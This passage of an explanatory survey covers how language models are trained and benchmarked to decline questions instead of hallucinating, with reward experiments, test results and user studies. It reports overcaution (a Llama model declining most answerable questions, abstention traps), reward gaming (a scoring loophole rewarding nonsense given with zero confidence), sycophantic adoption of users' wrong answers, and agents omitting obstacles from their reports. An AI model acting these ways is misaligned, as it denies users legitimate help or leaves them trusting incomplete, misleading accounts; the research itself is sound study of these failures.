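| Before this training | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| Two-level reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| Three-level reward | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

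Compared with the untrained Llama, the model trained with the three-level reward gave less than half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. That comparison makes the three-level reward look slightly better than it is, because any reinforcement learning on such questions tends to raise accuracy. Compared with models trained with the two-level reward, those trained with the three-level reward gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. By this measure, they could have answered roughly 12% to 22% of the questions they declined. That is still a very good tradeoff, and much better than Llama's after training on the "I don't know" labels.

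The researchers also changed the reward for declining, using Llama with documents on CRAG. The thresholds in the table follow from the rewards.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 lost about one right answer and avoided seven or eight wrong ones. Raising it again lost six right answers and avoided fewer than four wrong ones. This roughly matches the thresholds. The extra questions declined in the last step should be those the model had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right, and it would have answered about 63% of them correctly. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance, but their overall score, like the neutral reward, gives nothing for declining.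 If an "I don't know" is worth half a point to the user, the most cautious model scores highest.

Work from 2026 has built on this scheme. *TIAR* (2026) objects to fixing the threshold at 50% for every question and proposes a reward for declining that varies with the model's success rate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found across several models and datasets that the reward for declining directly controls how much accuracy a model gives up to hallucinate less. The size of the gain is harder to predict, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns against judging other experiments by TruthRL's gains, since the data, the judge and the training settings all differed.

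### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried just telling 11 leading models about the penalty, but the models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points. They then trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using a separate copy for each penalty.

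The first tests used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model with 1.7 billion parameters got 84% of the puzzles right and about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and about 3% wrong, and it declined the rest. It declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

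The result was less dramatic on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The experiment used 2,538 problems and a model with 4 billion parameters. The last two columns show each model's score under two different penalties, in points per hundred questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
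| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and removed one right answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 removed nine wrong answers and 26 right ones, so the model could have correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions it declined. That was still worthwhile for a user who loses ten points for a mistake, but it would irritate someone checking homework.

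Training a separate model for every level of risk is awkward, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with the penalty stated in each question. It declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but the rate varied by only eight percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty alone did slightly better. A model seems to learn a single level of caution much more easily than it learns to adjust its caution to a stated penalty, which is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state penalties in test questions.

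One practical advantage of having separate models is that when one abstains, another can try the question. The researchers sent each MATH problem to the most cautious model first, then to bolder ones until one answered. When they left out the model trained without a penalty, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using about one and a half models per problem on average. On its own, that model got almost the same share right but 11.4% wrong.

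Asking the same model again also helped. When the researchers repeated each declined logic puzzle up to 64 times, the share of right answers from the model trained with a penalty of 1 rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers rose by only about four points. The model had evidently been declining many puzzles it could solve. ChatGPT's tendency to answer a question it had declined after a slight rephrasing looks like the same fault.

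### Models that give up too early

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model produces during training. If every reply in a group is either wrong or "I don't know", declining gets the highest reward, and training pushes the model towards it even if a few more attempts would have produced the right answer. Once the model declines every time, all the replies get the same reward and it stops learning from that question.

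*KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". In its pilot study, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, such groups were common early in training and could keep accuracy from rising or even lower it. The TruthRL figures are consistent with this, since the two-level reward produced more right answers in every column. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of these collapses as a caveat to scoring schemes that penalize errors.

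In Reinforced Hesitation, a model trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers declined 97% of the easier logic puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. A developer who wants a very careful system therefore can't simply set a very high penalty.

Training can also fail to teach a model to decline. If the model never says "I don't know" during training, the reward has nothing to reinforce, so developers may first need to show it examples of declining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes experiments that varied both the reward and these initial examples but still ran into limits on exploration on open-ended tasks.

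### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead had the model always answer and report its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* summarizes the reward as correctness plus a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

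In the simplest form, with equal weights, a right answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it scores 0.49 on average by reporting 70% confidence, but 0.43 by reporting 95%. The average score is always highest when the reported confidence matches the chance of being right, and when it does, answers more likely to be right score higher on average.

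If the score weighted the accuracy of the stated confidence twice as heavily as correctness, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average, even with its confidence correctly stated as 30%. The model could do better by writing obvious nonsense and reporting 0% confidence, which would lose nothing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore concludes that correctness must carry more weight than the accuracy of the stated confidence.

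This method is attractive because the developer can choose the threshold after training and use a different one for drug doses than for film trivia. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model of this kind on MATH to compare with their own method, Reinforced Hesitation. The two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher whenever there was one, and its lead was largest at high penalties. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, but the result is plausible because a high threshold depends on small differences near the top of the confidence scale. Reinforced Hesitation needed a separately trained model for each penalty to get that advantage.

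### New subjects and long answers

Learned caution carries over to new subjects to some extent, and seems to do so better in larger models. On ParaRel topics outside its training set, the largest R-Tuning model got 76% right when it answered, compared with 42% after ordinary training. The smallest model declined 59% of the questions and got only 44% right when it answered, slightly better than the 39% after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also asked about things that do not exist, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The largest model declined 98% of these questions after R-Tuning and 2% after ordinary training. However, every question in that set was unanswerable, so a program that always declined would have scored 100%.

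TruthRL's models trained only on CRAG, but they also made far fewer errors on the other three sets of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, right answers rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6%, while wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The model trained with "I don't know" labels declined 91.3% of the same problems and got 2.4% right. Over-caution may not fully explain this result, since ordinary training on CRAG answers also cut accuracy to 16.3%. Training on short factual answers had probably damaged the model's ability to work through a problem, so many of the answers it withheld might have been wrong.

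Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one short, checkable answer. Schulman thought his remedy was fairly straightforward for such questions but much harder to apply to the long replies people usually get from ChatGPT, which mix true and false statements. If a hundred-line program contains one mistake, marking the whole reply wrong also penalizes the 99 good lines, and declining to write the program would be absurd. Human ratings don't solve this, because OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two replies people would prefer, not how much more accurate the preferred reply was. Schulman said the raters went by "what's convincing, what sounds right".

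GopherCite's explanations come closest to long answers among these experiments, but the system could only keep or withhold the entire reply. Gekhman and colleagues say their advice to leave unknown facts out of training data still needs testing on longer text, where a single example may contain dozens of claims, only some of them familiar to the model. Newer work such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) addresses long answers directly. A model writing a biography needs to omit or qualify the one date it is unsure of, and a reward for the whole reply gives little indication of which date that is.

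## Test results that separate right, wrong and declined answers

Testing a model's caution, like training it, requires someone to mark every reply, so most tests also use short questions with one agreed answer.

### How the questions are written and marked

SimpleQA, which grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, is now too easy for systems that can look things up. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search gets 95.1% of the questions right. Since the test has an estimated error rate of around 3%, it leaves little room to measure further improvement in such systems, although it is still hard for models working from memory.

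*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Version 1.1 came out in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question and has no search engine or other tools.

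A model could do well on a public test by memorizing the published answers during training. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps some questions private. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so memorizing doesn't seem to have helped much.

Language models often grade the answers too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, a study of search systems, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had two models label the same sample of replies, and the labels matched 94.4% of the time. Simpler methods can fail because of formatting. In another part of the study, a program accepted only lines that began with "Exact answer:", and it rejected 23 replies from one model because that line was in bold. Counting these unreadable replies as abstentions would have made the model look more cautious than it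 was.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

News reports on these tests usually quote a single hallucination rate, but testers calculate it in different ways. One way is to divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, which gives the error rate used so far. Artificial Analysis divides it by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partly right or declined to answer. This second rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

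The table shows the results under both definitions for Systems A and B from the earlier example, and for a new System C that answers many more questions correctly but never declines.

| Out of 100 questions | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 | 95 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% | 100% |

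By the second definition, C has the same rate as A and three times the rate of B, although it gives only a third as many wrong answers as B. Any system that answers every question, with at least one answer wrong and none only partly right, has a rate of 100%. A system that declines every question has a rate of zero.

A model with little knowledge can still get a low rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to determine how confident to be. The second rate is useful for comparing how readily models guess, but users can't tell from it how many mistakes to expect.

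### From fewer abstentions to more

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that early models that were larger or had more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this change.

Later results show that developers could reverse the trend. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

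| SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Per hundred questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But the newer model scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one, so almost anyone would prefer it.

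The improvement looks smaller when declined questions are left out. On questions this hard, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong in 54% of the answers it gave. It declined many questions it couldn't answer, but it would have needed to decline many more before its answers deserved much trust.

### Questions that nobody should answer outright

Every SimpleQA question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions that mostly test how systems respond when there is no clear answer. Some questions have no known answer, leave out necessary details or rest on a false assumption. Others ask about matters of opinion or depend on outdated information.

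In tests of 20 leading models, making a model larger did little to improve abstention (declining to answer). Training a model to reason through problems in writing made abstention worse, by 24% on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most heavily. A likely cause is that this training rewards solutions to problems that are all solvable and does not penalize failed attempts, so it does not teach the model when to decline.

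*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to indicate this in their answers. In these cases, developers need to connect this existing signal to the model's output, which should be easier than creating a signal from nothing.

*HalluLens* (2025), another collection of tests, found the opposite fault in one task, where Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they were unsure about, which may partly explain the result. The figure is the cruder measure of over-abstention, which also counts refusals of questions the model would have got wrong. A model this reluctant to answer could score very well on a test with only unanswerable questions.

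### Conversations with and without web search

HalluHard, published in February 2026 by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, comes closer to real conversation. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions for each. The Decoder reports these hallucination rates for two of the strongest models available at the time.

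| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are far higher than the same companies' models would show on a short quiz with search, partly because a long answer contains many claims that can be wrong. Search helped both models but helped Claude more, which reversed their ranking.

The researchers also checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On the research questions, search cut Claude's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of claims that the sources didn't support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had similarly few faulty references (6.4%), but it failed 51.6% of the checks for supporting content. Unsupported claims are harder to catch than invented references because the link leads to a real page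 on the right subject, and the user has to read it to discover that the claim isn't there.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn except in programming, perhaps because programming conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

Larger models did better on this test. Among Anthropic's models without search, the rate fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding, because a model that knows more can make fewer mistakes without becoming more willing to decline. Reasoning in writing generally helped too, but more of it didn't always help further, because it led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong.

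The researchers ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. Models tended to decline questions about invented things and make up answers about obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen fragments about an obscure subject, enough to trigger an answer but not to make it correct. This fits the finding by Lindsey and colleagues that a familiar name could switch off the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tests that use made-up names, like the novel *Starlight Reverie*, therefore probably make models look better at declining than they are.

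### The same score with three times as many mistakes

AA-Omniscience scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Scores range from −100 to 100, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of the 40 models scored above zero.

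The next table covers the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly gives the share it answered incorrectly. The 2025 figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder. The figures for the two Claude models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for the other two models come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. All figures are rounded.

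| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 | 15% |

Google's two models show the same pattern as OpenAI's two on SimpleQA. Argon got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier, but gave 34 fewer wrong answers per hundred. Its net score was higher almost entirely because it declined to answer more often.

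Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, answered slightly more often. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its net score did not change. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also answered more often than its predecessor when uncertain.

The four 2026 models have nearly equal net scores, although Fable 5.1 gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Argon. The scores are close only because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three times as large, Argon would score 29, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra and −4 for Fable 5.1. If it were half as large, Fable 5.1 would lead Argon by 55 to 47. The ranking depends on this penalty, so someone choosing between these models has to decide how large it should be.

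For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the published v1.1 standings with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for Argon and a rate of 11% for Carbon, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate.

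Carbon's score and rate together imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and between 4% and 5% wrong. Argon's 4% is not a share of all questions, so the two error figures are not directly comparable. Leaving aside partly right replies, Carbon answered about 63% of the questions, and roughly 93% of its answers were right. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its net score implies that it got 22% of all questions wrong. Per hundred questions, Carbon therefore gave about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

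Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests, not just specialist ones, to stop rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including AA-Omniscience v1.1 in the company's overall index of AI models, where it contributes up to 15 points out of 100. Up to ten of those points depend on accuracy and up to five on a low hallucination rate.

Under this formula, a program that declined every question would earn five points, while a model that answered everything and got 40% right would earn only four. A model can even lose points by answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, out of those it had declined, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its 22 wrong answers would be divided by 31 questions instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, and it would lose 0.11 points. The net score doesn't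 have this problem.

### How an earlier remark changes the answer

AA-Omniscience asks each question on its own. In a conversation, earlier statements by the system or the user can change whether the system declines. Pagadala and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with questions that require combining facts from several documents. They had four openly released models answer from memory, then asked each model the questions it got wrong a second time, with its wrong answer placed in the conversation. In one version, the assistant had offered that answer as an uncertain guess. In another, the assistant had stated it flatly, and in a third, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked for confirmation.

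The models also received passages to read. When a passage was on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, declining was usually the sensible reply. Google's Gemma declined 57.8% of the time, averaged over all the wordings, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 31.9%. Nvidia's Nemotron declined less than 1% of the time. When the passage did contain the answer, all four models nearly always answered.

Gemma's rate of declining was 31.9 percentage points lower when the assistant had already stated an answer flatly than with no earlier answer. Of 383 questions Gemma had declined with no earlier answer, it adopted the wrong answer on 160 after seeing that answer stated confidently. A system can therefore repeat a confident error when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know.

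An insistent user, by contrast, raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, but barely changed it in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may be an artefact, because they asked the model to confirm a claim and counted a reply that it could not confirm it as an abstention. Insistence also lowered accuracy when the passages contained the right answer. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, with more of the lost right answers replaced by abstentions than by the user's wrong answer. Nemotron mostly gave in, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%.

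For these results, the researchers gave the models passages to read. They also let two of the models search for themselves. In 19 of 51 trials, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing. The user gets neither a wrong answer nor an "I don't know", and no sign of what went wrong. Pagadala and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately from abstentions.

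An agent doing longer work can hide a gap more easily because it has other things to report. In November 2026, OpenAI found that in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Every sentence in such a report may be true, but a user who reads about the finished parts will probably assume the rest is finished too, much as a reader assumes that an answer given without hedging is known to be true.

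### From test questions to ordinary ones

Test writers choose questions that are difficult for models, and Artificial Analysis removed the easy ones. That helps to separate the models but exaggerates how much the difference matters in everyday use. Suppose people ask a chatbot mostly common questions, and both Fable 5.1 and Carbon can answer 98 out of 100 correctly. If their hallucination rates on v1.1 carried over to the other two questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 1.4 wrong answers and Carbon about 0.2, a gap of about 1.2, compared with 17 on the test. For a lawyer who asks mostly about obscure cases, the test may be a better guide than this estimate.

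The right mix of questions depends on what people ask, so nobody can work it out from the test itself. The index that AA-Omniscience feeds into is also mainly in English, and the models take the test without a search engine, which many people's chatbots now have. HalluHard allows search and follow-up questions, but a model plays the user and may not ask the vague or mistaken questions that a person would.

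The tested system may also differ from the one a customer gets. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and the highest uses 11 times as much text as the lowest. The figures in the table for the first version of AA-Omniscience are for the highest setting. Artificial Analysis also tested it with a feature that passes requests flagged as unsafe to other Claude models. Those models produced about 4% of the output across the company's full set of tests. Audits of public chatbots avoid some of these differences by testing the products themselves.

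## Experiments on how people respond to wrong, hedged and declined answers

A test can count how often a chatbot answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer, but the value of a cautious system also depends on what people do with its replies. Hedges don't help someone who ignores them, and someone irritated by "I don't know" may switch to a system that makes things up. Some experiments measure how much people like a reply or a system, while others measure how much they rely on it. These results can differ, since people may enjoy using a system that leads them into mistakes, or make better decisions with one they would rather not use again.

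### Satisfaction with false answers and with none

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared correct answers, false answers and abstentions. The researchers showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, with an AI system's reply to every one. The questions came from TruthfulQA and covered subjects such as health, law and finance, but not politics or obscure trivia. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct two-sentence answer to each question, then a believable version with an important fact changed. An abstention read "I'm unable to answer that question."

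Each group saw 18 replies. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. The remaining replies were split equally between correct and false answers. In each pair of groups with the same number of abstentions, one group saw abstentions without a reason, and the other was given a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

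| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Every group that saw abstentions liked them least, much less than the false answers. Yet participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5.

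These ratings would make a poor training signal. Raters scored correct answers about 2.5 points higher than bare abstentions and false answers about 1.8 points higher, so a false answer gained roughly 70% as much as a correct one. Under the scoring rule described earlier, this is a negative penalty for mistakes, and no amount of doubt would justify declining. Nahar and colleagues raise the same concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They imagine a rater who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, suspects that "State College" is wrong, and still prefers it to being told that the model doesn't know.

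The false answers received an accuracy rating of 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought they were partly right or couldn't tell. The researchers revealed the deception only at the end. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that people like answers they know to be false. The researchers also asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer", and a reply without an answer can hardly score well on that question. Afterwards, participants were close to neutral on average about whether they would rather get some answer than none, though their opinions varied widely.

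Although participants disliked individual abstentions, the five groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the system at the end of the session on 13 points, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it seemed. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained abstentions (3.21) than with none (3.38), a difference that was only just statistically significant.

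### Whether caution earns trust

Nahar and colleagues found that participants judged answers from systems that sometimes declined to be no more accurate, and no more confident, than answers from the system that always replied. Participants did take an abstention as a sign of doubt about that one question, and rated the AI's confidence about 46 percentage points lower when it declined than when it answered.

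But the participants were right not to give extra credit. The researchers had replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers with abstentions, so every system was right in half of the answers it gave (nine of 18, eight of 16 or seven of 14). In effect, these systems declined at random. Participants saw no system like System B in the earlier example, which mostly declined questions that System A got wrong. To test whether people give credit for useful caution, researchers would need systems that abstain mainly when they are likely to be wrong, and enough feedback for users to notice.

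Even if both explained abstentions had replaced false answers, average satisfaction would have been about 3.26 on these ratings, still below the 3.38 for a system that never declined. A developer who judges systems by how much people like each reply will therefore undervalue abstentions, even those that replace false answers.

### People who want a definite answer

Psychologists call a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity the "need for cognitive closure". Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". They expected abstentions to especially annoy high scorers, but the satisfaction gap between answers and abstentions was almost the same for people who scored well below average (1.96 points) and well above it (1.93).

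People with a strong need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a weak need. Those with a strong need rated the system that never declined 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did, while those with a weak need showed no significant preference.

These differences are modest, and the researchers could only observe the trait, so something else about these people may explain the differences. If they hold up, though, they are a good argument against letting an assistant guess more freely for users who seem to like it, because those users would see more false answers and be less likely to notice them.

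### How a system says no

When there were two abstentions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention less dissatisfying but can't make up for frequent ones.

Repetition may be part of the cause. The researchers used only two reasons, so participants who saw two abstentions read each reason once, and those who saw four read each reason twice. A reason may have sounded like a stock excuse the second time. A system that named the particular fact it was missing might do better when it abstains more often, but the researchers did not test this.

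The reasons were also made up, since neither model had searched for anything or found a conflict. The researchers warn against treating the explanations as reports of a model's internal state. Participants were still more satisfied when they were given reasons. A company could therefore make its abstentions more popular by adding plausible, made-up reasons, but this would introduce another kind of false statement.

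Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. They ran one study on denials due to the system's technical limits and another on denials due to policies that restrict what it may say. Participants found the baseline, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

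Changing the subject is risky when a system lacks the knowledge to answer. LaMDA did this when it could not support its claim about Rosalie Gascoigne, and a user might not have noticed that anything was missing. A system that changes the subject should therefore first state that the original question remains unanswered.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse some requests. People viewed refusals with an explanation more favorably than direct ones, but they still preferred full compliance. Voters on a public comparison site also penalize responses that refuse on ethical grounds. These findings help with how to word a refusal, but they are little help in deciding how often a system should admit ignorance. A model that refuses a forbidden request could often have fulfilled it, so the user compares the refusal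 with the thing they wanted, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge could only have offered a guess.

### What a wrong suggestion does to a decision

Researchers have to look at what people decide to learn whether an abstention leaves them better off, because satisfaction ratings can't show this. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues did so in *Know What Not To Know* (2023), using a simple sorting task and simulated software. The 108 participants, all living in Britain, read 30 phrases and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. The software always labelled the 20 clear phrases correctly. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For these, one group saw the correct label, one saw no label and one saw the wrong label.

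| Software's suggestion on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Competence rating (out of 7) | Trustworthiness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants whom the software misled rated it about as highly as those it helped, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants never learned which suggestions were wrong. In the group that saw wrong labels, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced them, although the group's accuracy was 27 points lower than that of people who saw no suggestion.

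The accuracy figures allow an estimate of the penalty in the decision rule. Compared with no suggestion, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 7 points and a wrong one lowered it by 27, so the harm from a wrong suggestion was nearly four times the benefit of a correct one. By this measure, a suggestion would be worth giving only if it had more than about a 79% chance of being right. The estimate is rough because the 7-point gain was not statistically significant, and it depends on how well people do without a suggestion.

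The conditions were favourable to abstention. Papenmeier and colleagues told participants in advance that the software had not reached a decision on some phrases, and the software declined only phrases that people had also found hard. The researchers wanted to test next how people react when a system abstains on clear cases. People would probably judge a chatbot more harshly for declining an easy question.

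A false answer can also mislead people when they should leave a question open. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-generated personas, fictional characters that represent a group of people and answer questions about themselves. When asked something their data could not answer, the personas made up an answer 52% of the time. Users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases, or more than a quarter of all cases, and were significantly more likely to get the question wrong than when the persona had not made up an answer.

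### Adding "I'm not sure, but"

A hedged reply still gives the user an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedging affects people's reliance on such answers. In the experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw replies from a fictional search assistant, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Everyone could use any other resource.

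The assistant was right on four questions and wrong on four. It never hedged with one group. With a second group, half of its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. The percentages in this table and the next are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

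| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points but reduced people's wish to use the system. Impersonal hedges did not reduce that wish, but the gain in accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant. A company choosing its wording to keep customers would pick impersonal hedges or none.

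People who used no AI did best, probably because the assistant was wrong half the time. The next table separates the questions the assistant answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
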